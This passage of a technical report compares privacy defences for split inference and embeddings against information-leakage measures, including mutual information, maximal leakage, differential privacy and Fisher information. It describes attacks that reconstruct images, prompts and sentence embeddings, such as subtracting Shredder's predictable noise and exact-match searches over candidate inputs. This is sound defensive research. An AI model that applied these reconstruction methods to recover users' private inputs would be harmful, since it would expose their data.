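In one Shredder experiment, the server's task was to classify the gender of celebrities from photographs, and the secret was which of 24 celebrities each photograph showed. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared Shredder with Deep Private Feature Extraction (DPFE), an earlier defence that adds a module to the network and retrains all of it to hide a chosen attribute. They tested Shredder both in its general form and with an extra loss term that rewards mistakes by an identity classifier.

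Shredder with the extra term caused more identity mistakes than DPFE when the server had to stay highly accurate on gender, but DPFE caused more when the server could be less accurate. General Shredder caused the fewest identity mistakes of the three, although it removed the most information overall.

This can happen because identifying one of 24 people takes at most 4.6 bits. By the estimates above, the noise removed more than 21,000 bits from VGG-16's activations, and it could do that without removing any of those 4.6. Engineers who know what they want to hide should therefore include it in the loss. The general loss is meant for cases where they don't know, and in those cases a drop in total mutual information doesn't guarantee that any particular secret is protected.

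Mireshghallah and colleagues also say that their measure targets average privacy and guarantees nothing to an individual user. Their experiments included the identity classifier, but they did not try to reconstruct an input.

### Noise in a nearly fixed order

The saved order is a more serious problem because it makes the noise predictable. If a device draws 9,216 values from a known Laplace distribution and sorts them, the thousandth largest will be about 1.53 times the distribution's scale, give or take 0.03. Shredder always puts that value in the same position. An attacker who knows the scale and the order can therefore calculate the expected noise at every position and subtract it.

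The calculation below shows how much noise would be left, assuming the attacker knows which of the 20 distributions the device used. The tensor sizes are inferred from the memory that Mireshghallah and colleagues report for storing the 20 orders.

| Network | Elements in the noise tensor | Noise variance left after subtraction | Increase in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 120 | 4.3% | 23 times |
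| AlexNet | 9,216 | 0.10% | about 970 times |
| VGG-16 | 25,088 | 0.04% | about 2,400 times |

The random choice among 20 distributions adds little protection. It adds at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to the attacker's uncertainty, and the attacker can try all 20. If the device's last layer sets negative activations to zero, the right distribution should often be easy to recognise, because subtracting the correct noise would leave many values close to zero and almost none clearly below it.

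Mireshghallah and colleagues offer a proof that Shredder maximises privacy with minimal effect on accuracy, but the proof assumes that the elements of the noise are drawn independently. Sorting them into a saved order breaks that assumption. If the elements were independent, every order would be equally likely, so fixing the order of n elements removes log₂(n!) bits of the noise's entropy. That is about 660 bits for LeNet and 108,000 for AlexNet.

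The stated reason for the sorting is that a newly drawn noise tensor, arranged in the saved order, stays close to the trained one, which preserves accuracy. That closeness also lets an attacker predict the noise.

The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the device's part of the network, but it doesn't specify whether the attacker also knows the stored orders. Relying on their secrecy would be risky because every user's device holds a copy, and an attacker with a device could also learn the orders by sending known inputs and subtracting the clean activations from the noised ones. An attacker who knew the scales but not the orders would find the noise much harder to predict. An accurate estimate of mutual information would reflect the fixed order, but the proxy in the loss cannot.

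### Estimates used as training losses

Later systems replaced the proxy with an estimate of mutual information that training can lower directly. The Stained Glass Transform, described by Roberts and colleagues, also learns its noise, but the three systems below change the representation itself and add no noise.

Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrivaScissors*, split an image classifier into three parts, with the first and last layers on the device and the rest on a server. They wanted to hide both the image and the predicted label. For the image they used an estimate called CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound), which relies on a decoder trained to reconstruct inputs from representations. If q(x|r) is the probability density that the decoder assigns to input x after seeing representation r, the estimate is

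average of ln q(x|r) − average of ln q(x′|r),

where x is the true input and x′ is another input picked at random. If the representation reveals nothing, the decoder favours neither and the difference is zero.

Duan and colleagues assume that the decoder's errors are Gaussian with variance 1. The estimate is then half the difference between the squared distance from the decoder's picture to a random image and the squared distance from that picture to the true image. Training alternates between improving the decoder and changing the device's layers so that the decoder's pictures come no closer to the true image than to any other. The researchers estimate the information about the label similarly, with a classifier instead of a decoder.

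CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the decoder is close enough to the true distribution of inputs given the representation. Duan and colleagues used a single-layer decoder. They also derived a minimum error for any reconstruction, but the formula includes the unknown divergence between their decoder and the true distribution, so it doesn't give a usable number.

Eguard protects sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent a whole text and that companies often store in searchable databases. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, pass each embedding through a 24-layer transformer that produces a protected version. They estimate mutual information with a second network, S, which scores pairs of texts and protected embeddings:

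average of S over true pairs − ln(average of eˢ over mismatched pairs).

For any choice of S, this value is at most the true mutual information, apart from sampling error. Training adjusts S to raise the value and adjusts the transformer to lower it. Because texts are discrete, Liu and colleagues replace each one with a vector from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress texts and restore them. The loss also includes the error on the user's task and a CLUB term that keeps keywords distinct from their antonyms.

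Minimising a lower bound gives weak protection, because a low value may mean either that little information remains or that S has failed to detect it. Liu and colleagues cite a result that the estimate approaches the true value with a suitable network and unlimited samples, but a user cannot tell from this how far off a particular estimate is.

An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), has an objective with the opposite sign, which would increase the mutual information between the text and its protected embedding. Both versions report the same attack scores for T5 and LLaMA2 embeddings, so the difference in sign is probably an error in the write-up rather than a change of method.

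*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) protects prompts sent to a language model. The user's device runs the model's first four layers, each followed by a small trainable module called a privacy adapter. The adapter compresses each token's activations from 4,096 numbers (in LLaMA-2-7B) to as few as 256, then expands them again. The method trains the adapters against an attacker that predicts each token from the activations at its position, and penalises poor next-token predictions by the full model. A weight λ sets how much privacy counts relative to prediction.

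The entropy of a token minus this attacker's average cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information between the token and the activations at its position. The paper sometimes calls it an upper bound, but a better attacker could reveal more. Noorbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their training quantity doesn't directly bound the information about the whole prompt, because the model's attention layers spread information about each token to other positions. They defend it on the grounds that current attacks mostly guess tokens one position at a time, and leave training against an attacker that reads the whole sequence to future work.

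### Results against attacks

None of the three papers reports how many bits remain after training. Their evidence is how often attacks fail, which is easier to interpret than a percentage drop but depends on the attacks chosen.

Duan and colleagues kept only one convolutional layer of the image classifier on the device, which makes reconstruction relatively easy. One attacker trained an inversion network on a few images of its own, 40 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. Another knew the device's weights and searched for an image whose representation matched the one received. Duan and colleagues scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, PrivaScissors lowered the score below 0.2 for both attackers and reduced classification accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. With an accuracy loss of less than half a percentage point, it also made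 an attack on the predicted label no better than random guessing.

The PrivaScissors paper compares its defence with an older one that also penalises mutual information but estimates it differently. At about 76% accuracy, the inversion network's pictures scored 0.74 against the older defence and 0.16 against PrivaScissors. Two systems that both minimise mutual information can therefore protect images very differently, depending on how they estimate it.

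Liu and colleagues tested Eguard against language models trained to reconstruct text from its embedding. They measured word overlap with F1, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of original words recovered. For movie reviews embedded by the T5 model, Eguard reduced F1 from 93.9% to 4.75%, while accuracy at classifying their sentiment fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Defences based on differential privacy left F1 at 6.75% and 9.35%, but cut sentiment accuracy to 54.6% and 60.7%. Eguard also reduced F1 to between 3.9% and 5.3% for three OpenAI embedding models.

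Eguard provides the most direct evidence that mutual information is a useful guide. Liu and colleagues replaced mutual information in the loss with other measures, including squared error, cosine similarity and how badly a trained attacker failed, and each one gave a worse combination of protection and accuracy. This supports using estimated mutual information to choose between designs, at least on the one dataset they tested, but it doesn't show that the estimate was close to the true value.

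Prompts are harder to protect. The table shows the share of tokens that attackers recovered from LLaMA-2-7B when it used the narrowest adapters and λ = 0.5. The fresh classifier is an attacker of the kind Luo and colleagues devised, trained after the adapters were finished. The search attack looks for embeddings that reproduce the activations. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

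| Dataset | Fresh classifier, no defence | Attacker from training | Fresh classifier | Search attack | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 47.4% | 33.7 → 90.1 |
| Medical questions | 88.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 47.5% | 25.9 → 60.1 |
| Legal cases | 96.7% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 46.0% | 7.8 → 11.9 |

The adapters roughly halve recovery, but they greatly reduce prediction quality on the first two datasets. The main comparison with other defences makes them look slightly better than they are. Its figures of 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.2% are the scores of the attacker used in training, mislabelled as results against a fresh classifier. On airline reviews, the fresh classifier recovered 63.4%.

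Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that the lost tokens are mostly sensitive. They count 118 common words and punctuation marks as harmless and everything else as sensitive. At the strongest setting, λ = 0.9, attackers recovered 54% to 58% of sensitive tokens and at least 88% of common ones. But a token counts as protected whenever the attacker's guess isn't an exact match. In one of their examples, at a weaker setting, the original question is about patients with "Gangrene" and the attacker recovers a question about individuals with "gangrene". "Gangrene" counts as protected because the capitalization differs, although the attacker has learned the diagnosis.

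Some loss of quality is unavoidable when the server generates text. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that the activations can't carry more information about the next token than they carry about the prompt. A gender classifier can in principle work with one bit, but a chatbot needs the content of the user's question, so training can remove much less information.

### Removing information or hiding it

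An attack can fail because the information is gone or because the attacker doesn't know how to read it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove a theorem that helps distinguish these cases. Suppose a defence replaces activations h with h + δ(h), where δ is a fixed function. If different values of h always give different results, the change can be undone, and the result has the same mutual information with the prompt as h. This always holds when δ changes more slowly than h, as it does in many defences that make small learned adjustments.

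In tests of adapters of this kind, which add a correction to the activations instead of replacing them, the attacker's accuracy fell to about 50% during training. A fresh attacker then recovered more than 85% of tokens from the same activations. Judged by the training loss, leakage would have appeared to fall sharply, although almost nothing had been removed. Shredder's noise comes close to this case, because most of it is a fixed tensor that an informed attacker can subtract.

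Noorbakhsh and colleagues say their adapters avoid the problem because compressing 4,096 numbers into 256 must lose information. This is true for arbitrary vectors, but the compressed version may still identify the token. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a token contains at most 15 bits of information, and 256 numbers could hold far more even at one bit each. The paper's results also suggest that compression alone gives little protection. With the same narrow adapters but a privacy weight of only 0.1, the attacker used in training still recovered 90.0% of tokens in airline reviews, compared with 91.1% without any defence. Most of the protection came from training against that attacker, so it may depend on how closely real attackers resemble it.

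The same concern applies to Eguard and PrivaScissors, which also always send the same output for the same input. Unless two inputs produce the same output, the true mutual information is as high as it can be, however low the estimate is. Training lowers the amount that a certain kind of decoder can extract. That has practical value, and Eguard held up against informed attackers of this kind. Liu and colleagues let one attacker use the defence itself to generate training data, and F1 rose only to about 6%. Another attacker trained a network to reverse the protection and recovered less than 8% of tokens.

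These attackers still had to learn a general rule for turning vectors into text. An attacker who has the device's weights and a short list of possible inputs can instead run each candidate through the same layers and see which output matches exactly. For a database entry that states one of ten diagnoses, this takes ten tries. For prompts, the attacker could use the left-to-right search described by Nikolaou and colleagues and include the adapters in each step. Noorbakhsh and colleagues don't report trying this search, though their threat model gives the attacker the adapter weights.

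Random noise would prevent an exact match. Noorbakhsh and colleagues decided against it because it makes the model's answers impossible to reproduce and, in their tests, reduced accuracy too much. On airline reviews, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of the device's layers left 76.4% of tokens recoverable. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 cut recovery to 17.2%, but it also raised perplexity to 2,537, compared with 32.9 without noise, which makes the model useless.

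## The case that an average hides the successful guess

The best-known objection to mutual information comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. By 2009 most researchers in the field were settling on mutual information as the measure. Smith (2009) argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that this was a mistake, because a program can leak few bits on average and still let an attacker guess the secret in one try.

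### Smith's two programs

Smith's secret is a number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. He compared two programs:

- The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and outputs 1 otherwise.
- The fixed-bits program always outputs the last k + 1 bits of the secret.

Neither program uses randomness, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8 and each multiple of 8 with probability 2⁻⁸ᵏ, which gives

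I = (7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × 8k ≈ k + 0.169 bits.

The fixed-bits program leaks k + 1 bits, so it is slightly worse by this measure. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the secret one time in eight, so an attacker's success rate is at least 1/8. The fixed-bits program leaves 7k − 1 bits completely unknown, so the success rate is 1/2⁷ᵏ⁻¹. For a 64-bit secret, the all-or-nothing program leaks 8.17 bits with a success rate of 12.5%, and the fixed-bits program leaks 9 bits with a success rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

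Smith's complaint is mainly about the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), which is about 7k bits for both programs. For the all-or-nothing program, this is an average of no uncertainty in an eighth of runs and almost 8k bits in the rest. Entropy can be large even when a secret is easy to guess. If half of all users keep a default password and the other half choose 1,000 random bits, the password has an entropy of about 501 bits, but an attacker who tries the default is right half the time.

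Guesswork, the average number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the most likely values first, doesn't solve this problem. For a 64-bit secret, it is about 7 × 10¹⁸ for the all-or-nothing program and 2 × 10¹⁶ for the fixed-bits program. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program appears nearly 400 times safer, because the runs in which the attacker learns almost nothing dominate the average.

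### The success-rate ceiling in Smith's example

Smith's example is consistent with the ceiling on attack success that follows from mutual information and the prior success rate. The table shows this ceiling for both programs at three secret lengths. The ceilings were calculated for this report and are not in Smith's paper.

| Secret | Program | Mutual information (bits) | Ceiling | Actual success rate |
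|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | All-or-nothing | 2.17 | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| 16 bits | Fixed-bits | 3 | 23.7% | 0.01% |
| 64 bits | All-or-nothing | 8.17 | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| 64 bits | Fixed-bits | 9 | 15.0% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ % |
| 256 bits | All-or-nothing | 32.17 | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| 256 bits | Fixed-bits | 33 | 13.1% | practically zero |

For the all-or-nothing program, the ceiling is nearly exact. It implies that an attacker would succeed at most about one time in eight. It would be a mistake to consider 8 bits a small leak because it is only an eighth of a 64-bit secret. Readers can easily make the same mistake with percentages of information removed, like those reported for Shredder.

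If the leak is small in absolute terms, guesses cannot succeed often. Suppose the program reveals a 64-bit secret only when the secret is divisible by 1,024. The mutual information falls to 0.064 bits, the ceiling on the success rate to 0.12%, and the actual success rate to 0.10%.

The limit on the attacker's success rate is far too high for the fixed-bits program. Smith describes a similar program that reveals the last 5 bits of a 32-bit number. Fano's inequality allows a success rate of almost 19%, but the true rate is 1 in 134 million. Smith also points out that the all-or-nothing program rules out a tighter general limit. It leaks fewer bits than the fixed-bits program, yet attackers succeed an eighth of the time, so any limit based only on the number of bits leaked and the prior must allow that success rate.

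The ceiling still holds in this example, but the example shows that mutual information can rank two leaky designs in the wrong order. This is a problem for engineers who use mutual information to choose between defences or to train noise, because their leaks are often far too large for the ceiling to rule anything out.

### Min-entropy leakage and g-leakage

Smith proposed to measure the thing he cared about directly. The best attacker's chance of naming the secret in one try is max P(x) before seeing the output and

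Σ_y max_x P(x) P(y|x)

after seeing it. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the second number divided by the first. If the attacker becomes eight times as likely to guess correctly, the leakage is 3 bits. When the secret is uniform and the program deterministic, the measure is simply the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For a 64-bit secret, that is about 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 for the fixed-bits program, which puts them in the right order.

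Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between programs, and Smith describes two. By this measure, a program that always reveals all but the last 3 bits of the secret leaks 61 bits, the same as the all-or-nothing program. An attacker who gets eight guesses will always find the secret with the first program, while the all-or-nothing program still protects it seven times in eight. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because the attacker knows when the output is the secret and can avoid guessing otherwise. Mutual information does distinguish the two programs, assigning 61 bits to the first and 8.17 to the all-or-nothing program.

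Smith's measure also fails to show how much repeated queries can reveal. It assigns 1 bit of leakage both to asking whether a secret equals some value and to asking whether it is above some value. But twenty equality questions test only twenty values, while twenty threshold questions can cut the number of possible values by a factor of about a million. Mutual information again distinguishes the two, since for a uniform 64-bit secret an equality question leaks almost nothing and a well-chosen threshold question leaks a full bit.

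An attacker may also be content with a partly correct guess. Alvim and colleagues introduced g-leakage to account for this, as Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022) explain in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*. A gain function g assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of true value and guess. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the attacker's best expected score.

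In the earlier four-city example, the server reads the right city 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the attacker scores 1 for the right city and 0.5 for the other city in the same state, the expected score is 0.375 for a blind guess and 0.75 for a guess based on the reading, so the g-leakage is 1 bit. If near misses score nothing, the g-leakage equals the min-entropy leakage, log₂(0.70/0.25) ≈ 1.49 bits. The designer has to choose the scores to match the harm each guess would cause.

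### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, removed that decision by taking the worst case over everything an attacker might want to know. Let U be any discrete secret that is related to the output Y only through the input X. It could be X itself, an attribute of X, or something X merely hints at, such as a password that an eavesdropper infers from the timing of keystrokes. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can raise the chance of guessing any such U. For discrete inputs and outputs, they proved that it equals

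L(X→Y) = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x),

where the maximum covers every input with nonzero probability.

The proof of the upper bound starts with the chance that the secret is u and the output is y, which is the sum over inputs of P(x) P(u|x) P(y|x). Replacing P(y|x) with its largest value over all inputs cannot lower the sum, which becomes P(u) × max_x P(y|x). Summing over outputs then shows that the posterior success rate is at most the prior success rate times Σ_y max_x P(y|x). To show that some secret reaches this bound, Issa and colleagues split each input into many equally likely pieces, apart from remainders. The attacker's best guess is then a piece of whichever input makes the output most likely.

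In the four-city channel, the largest probability for each of the four readings is 0.7. These sum to 2.8, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 2.8 ≈ 1.49 bits, compared with 0.64 bits of mutual information. No secret can therefore become more than 2.8 times as easy to guess.

Issa and colleagues proved that the limit stays the same if the attacker makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, tries to maximise an arbitrary non-negative gain or chooses what to guess after seeing the output. The limit also depends only on which inputs are possible, not on how likely each one is. This is an advantage over mutual information, since nobody knows the true distribution of prompts.

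### The gap between maximal leakage and mutual information

Maximal leakage is never below mutual information, and the two are equal only under strict conditions, which the fixed-bits program meets. Maximal leakage can exceed any constant multiple of mutual information. Issa and colleagues showed this with a fair bit that a noisy channel flips with probability f. The maximal leakage is log₂(2(1 − f)) bits and the mutual information is 1 − H₂(f) bits, where H₂ is the coin entropy from Fano's inequality, here in bits.

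| Chance of a flip | Best attacker's success rate | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.531 | 0.848 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.119 | 0.485 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.0072 | 0.138 |
| 49% | 51% | 0.0003 | 0.029 |

At a 45% flip rate, maximal leakage is 19 times as large as mutual information, and the ratio grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 50%. Issa and colleagues conclude that mutual information underestimates leakage.

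That is true of the raw numbers but not of the guarantees they give. Maximal leakage limits the attacker in the third row to 1.1 times the prior, or 55%. Mutual information of 0.0072 bits also limits the success rate to 55%. The mutual information looks tiny only because it shrinks with the square of the attacker's advantage, as in Pinsker's inequality.

The two measures do give different limits for other targets. The next table reuses the four-city channel and adds a third target, the street where the user lives. It assumes that each city has 250 equally likely streets and that the message contains no information about the street beyond its city.

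| Target | Prior | Best attack | Ceiling from mutual information | Ceiling from maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 50% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| City | 25% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Street | 0.1% | 0.28% | 12% | 0.28% |

Maximal leakage gives an exact limit for the street. For the state, its limit is 2.8 times 50%, which is useless because it is more than 100%. Mutual information still gives a limit for the state, but its limit for the street is about 40 times too high. A designer who can calculate both may use whichever limit is lower. Maximal leakage often suits passwords, names and addresses better because they are hard to guess blindly.

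Issa and colleagues also object that mutual information gets its meaning from compressing and transmitting data, not from security. This objection is much weaker now that Xiao and Devadas's ceiling gives mutual information a direct meaning in terms of attacks. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut point to another answer, a family of measures called maximal α-leakage that has maximal leakage at one end and mutual information at the other. For maximal leakage, the attacker's score depends on the probability of guessing correctly, and for mutual information it depends on the logarithm of the probability that the attacker assigned to the truth.

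Maximal leakage can also be used as a training penalty. Xiao and Khisti (2019), in *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms*, used a smooth approximation of it to train a network that alters data to hide a private label. On handwritten digits and cartoon faces, the network protected the label at least as well as earlier methods based on mutual information. For a simple case with two Gaussian classes and a limit on how much the data could change, they proved that minimising maximal leakage and minimising the best attacker's accuracy led to the same solution. They could prove this only without added noise.

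### A rare input that is always exposed

Every measure discussed so far, including maximal leakage, averages over outputs. A low average does not protect a person whose input is exposed.

Suppose a clinic's app handles 1,000 equally likely diagnoses. One version sends a blank message for 999 of them and sends the remaining one, Huntington's disease, in the clear. Another version sends any diagnosis in the clear with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise sends a blank.

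| | Huntington's always exposed | Random exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Best attacker's success rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Maximal leakage (bits) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest leakage from one output (bits) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Highest leakage about one input (bits) | 10.0 | 0.01 |

The first three rows are almost the same for both versions, but the first version is certain to expose a patient with Huntington's disease, while the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

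The fourth row is pointwise maximal leakage, which Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. It is the log of the largest factor by which a single output can improve a guess about any secret. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) recommends it because averages can severely understate the risk when some outputs are rare but revealing. Here it correctly flags the messages sent in the clear, but it doesn't show whether the risk always falls on the same patients.

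The last row does differ between the versions, and it comes from mutual information itself. I(X;Y) is the average, over inputs, of the divergence between the distribution of outputs for one input and the distribution of outputs overall. Anyone who can calculate this average can also look at its largest term. For Huntington's disease, that term is 10 bits, which is all the information in the diagnosis.

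Something similar can happen with noised embeddings. If the device adds the same amount of Gaussian noise to every token, tokens in crowded parts of the embedding table can be mistaken for their neighbours, but an isolated token is still easy to identify. In a table of 128,256 tokens, if one token's embedding is at least 12 noise standard deviations from every other, the nearest-neighbour attack identifies that token more than 99.9% of the time. If the token is rare, it barely affects the average.

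### Differential privacy's promise to each person

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for every input. In the local version, where each user adds noise before sending anything, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another. With ε = 1 and 1,000 equally likely diagnoses, an attacker can be at most 0.27% sure of any diagnosis, for any patient and any message.

Both versions of the clinic's app break this promise because neither can send the message "Huntington's disease" for any other diagnosis. The privacy blog "Ted is writing things" explains that the promise must hold for every possible output, but that a common relaxation allows a small probability δ of complete failure. The version with random exposure satisfies the relaxed definition with δ = 0.001. The version that always exposes Huntington's needs δ = 1, which gives no protection.

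Issa and colleagues accept that maximal leakage can be low even when some outputs are revealing, if those outputs are rare enough, and say this is wrong for an individual's medical data. For such cases they take the maximum over outputs instead of the average. Also taking the worst case over input distributions gives exactly the ε of local differential privacy. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, derived the same ε from guesswork. They proved that e^ε is the largest factor by which any single output can cut the average number of guesses an attacker needs, in the worst case over secrets and distributions. This version avoids the earlier problem with guesswork, which came from averaging over outputs.

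An average can also understate the risk to people whose data isn't unusual, if the attacker knows something about them. Steinke and Ullman (2020) show this in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* with a dataset in which every person has d random features and a secret label, each either +1 or −1. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature and receives the weighted sum of the features' correlations with the label.

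With 100 people and 10,000 features, and weights of ±1 chosen without looking at the data, replacing one person typically changes the answer by an amount on the order of 100. Noise of about that size looks sufficient for such weights, but not when an attacker who knows one person's features uses them as the weights. That person then contributes +10,000 or −10,000 depending on the label, while everyone else together contributes a random amount of about 1,000. Noise of 100 does not hide the label. Hiding it takes noise on the order of 10,000, as differential privacy would have required.

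The data in this example follow the assumed distribution exactly, but the analysis wrongly assumes that the attacker knows nothing beyond that distribution. Conditioning mutual information on the attacker's additional knowledge, as Xiao and Devadas do, can account for this, but the designer then has to predict what the attacker will know. Steinke and Ullman advise making assumptions about the data when estimating how accurate the results will be, but not when proving that they are private. A leaked diagnosis can't be taken back, whereas a wrong accuracy estimate can be corrected later.

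### What worst-case protection costs

The main argument against worst-case measures is that they require far more noise. Issa and colleagues prove that if an input can be any real number and the noise is independent and continuous, maximal leakage is infinite, however large the noise. The formula uses, for each output, the input that makes it most likely, and with an unlimited range some input always makes that output as likely as the noise allows. Pure differential privacy is also impossible with Gaussian noise, even for bounded inputs, because outputs far from the centre can be more likely under one input than another by any factor.

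The earlier example had 1,280 coordinates, a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,256, and Gaussian noise with 100 times the variance of the signal. The mutual information bound limited an attacker's chance of guessing the token to 60%. The table shows how much noise is needed to prove the same limit with stricter measures. Because embeddings are bounded, the estimates assume that every coordinate stays within √3 standard deviations of its mean.

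| Measure used in the proof | Type of noise | Noise standard deviation, as a multiple of the signal's |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Gaussian | 10 |
| Maximal leakage | Gaussian | about 160 |
| Local differential privacy | Laplace | about 520 |

The calculation assumes an embedding can fall anywhere within those bounds. Real tables fill only a small part of that space, so a more careful analysis would reduce the last two figures. The extra noise also provides stronger guarantees. Maximal leakage covers every distribution over the same tokens, and differential privacy covers every user and every message. Still, a server is unlikely to get much use from embeddings with noise 160 times as large as the signal.

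Balsa reaches a similar conclusion about location privacy, where differential privacy is often too resource-intensive or too disruptive. An average measure lets a designer settle for an acceptable overall level of protection, but some users then lose more privacy than others.

Worst-case measures can also give poor scores to systems that everyone accepts. Smith discusses one based only on the most revealing output. Under this measure, a password checker scores no better than a program that prints the password, because someone who happens to type the right password learns that it is right.

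Maximal leakage is also hard to measure from data, because an input that never appeared in the samples could change the answer. Issa and colleagues prove that no number of samples is enough to estimate it reliably unless one already knows a lower limit on the probability of the rarest possible input.

Adding noise isn't always the most efficient way to lower worst-case leakage. Issa and colleagues compared two ways of hiding the timing of keystrokes sent over a network, with the same average delay. Holding each packet for an independent random time leaked a third more, by their measure, than collecting packets and sending them at fixed intervals. A device could similarly limit leakage by rounding embeddings to a small set of values, since a deterministic mechanism's maximal leakage is the logarithm of its number of possible outputs. But to bring the leakage below the content of a token, the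 device would have to make some tokens indistinguishable to the server too.

Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and Troncoso (2020) propose a compromise in *Bayes Security*. Their measure considers only the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart, so it does not depend on how likely each secret is. They can estimate it without knowing the system's internals. They report that it allows a better balance between usefulness and protection than differential privacy when security requirements are high. For embeddings with equal Gaussian noise in every direction, those two secrets would be the tokens farthest apart in the embedding table, so the amount of noise would still depend on the most isolated tokens.

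## The case for bounding reconstruction error with Fisher information

An attacker who wants to see someone's photograph only needs a reconstruction that closely resembles it, so some researchers try to prove a minimum reconstruction error instead of limiting the bits leaked or the attacker's success rate. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, object that Mireshghallah and colleagues never tied mutual information to a concrete definition of privacy. Maeng and Guo's group prefers Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of outputs changes when the input changes slightly. A device can calculate it for each input from the derivatives of its own layers and the amount of noise.

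### The Cramér–Rao bound

Let f be the encoder, meaning the layers that run on the device. The device sends y = f(x) + n, where n is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The Jacobian J is the matrix of f's derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. The score s is the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to x, which here equals Jᵀn/σ². Averaging the score times its own transpose gives the Fisher information matrix:

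F(x) = JᵀJ/σ².

A steeper encoder raises F and more noise lowers it.

The Cramér–Rao bound converts F into a minimum error for an unbiased attacker, whose guesses average out to the true input whatever that input is. For a single number x and a guess g(y), the proof has three steps:

1. Unbiasedness means that ∫ g(y) p(y|x) dy = x for every x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives E[g·s] = 1.
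2. The score averages to zero, because the total probability stays at 1 as x changes. It follows that E[(g − x)·s] = 1.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 1 is at most E[(g − x)²] × E[s²], and E[s²] is F.

The mean squared error is therefore at least 1/F. For an input with d coordinates, a matrix version of the argument shows that the average squared error per coordinate is at least Tr(F⁻¹)/d, where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

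A made-up encoder for two pixels shows the arithmetic. It sends the sum of the pixels and a tenth of their difference, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The rows of J are (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1), and dividing JᵀJ by 0.01 gives

F = [101, 99; 99, 101] and F⁻¹ = [0.2525, −0.2475; −0.2475, 0.2525].

No unbiased attacker can therefore get the mean squared error per pixel below 0.2525. A simple attack reaches this limit. The attacker adds ten times the second output to the first and halves the result, which gives the first pixel plus an error of (n₁ + 10n₂)/2. That error has variance (0.01 + 1)/4 = 0.2525.

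The Fisher information matrix F has an eigenvalue of 200 for changes that brighten both pixels equally and 2 for changes that brighten one and darken the other. The attacker can therefore estimate the pixels' total brightness accurately but their contrast only poorly.

### Diagonal Fisher information leakage

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Kariyappa et al., 2022) brought this approach to split inference. It uses a simpler summary of F, diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL), which earlier work had applied to training data leaking through a model's weights. dFIL is Tr(F)/d, and an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL. To meet a chosen dFIL, the device sets the noise variance to Tr(JᵀJ)/(d × dFIL).

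In tests on handwritten digits, the reconstruction error of unbiased attacks never fell below 1/dFIL. An attack on a film recommendation model reconstructed the embeddings of the user and the film, then looked up the nearest entries in the embedding table. This attack succeeded less often as 1/dFIL rose, and almost never succeeded once 1/dFIL reached about 1.

The noise needed for this can ruin accuracy, so Maeng and colleagues added a layer that compresses the representation and a training penalty on encoders whose output changes sharply with small changes in the input. With the image classifier ResNet-18 split in the middle and 1/dFIL set to 10, these changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 17.75% to 86.93%, compared with 93.08% without noise. When they split the network after its first layer, accuracy was only 13.57% even with both changes, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

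A minimum error of 10 is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The pixels in this test had a variance of about 1, so an attacker who always submits the average picture has an error of about 1. The minimum of 10 applies only to attackers who don't guess this way.

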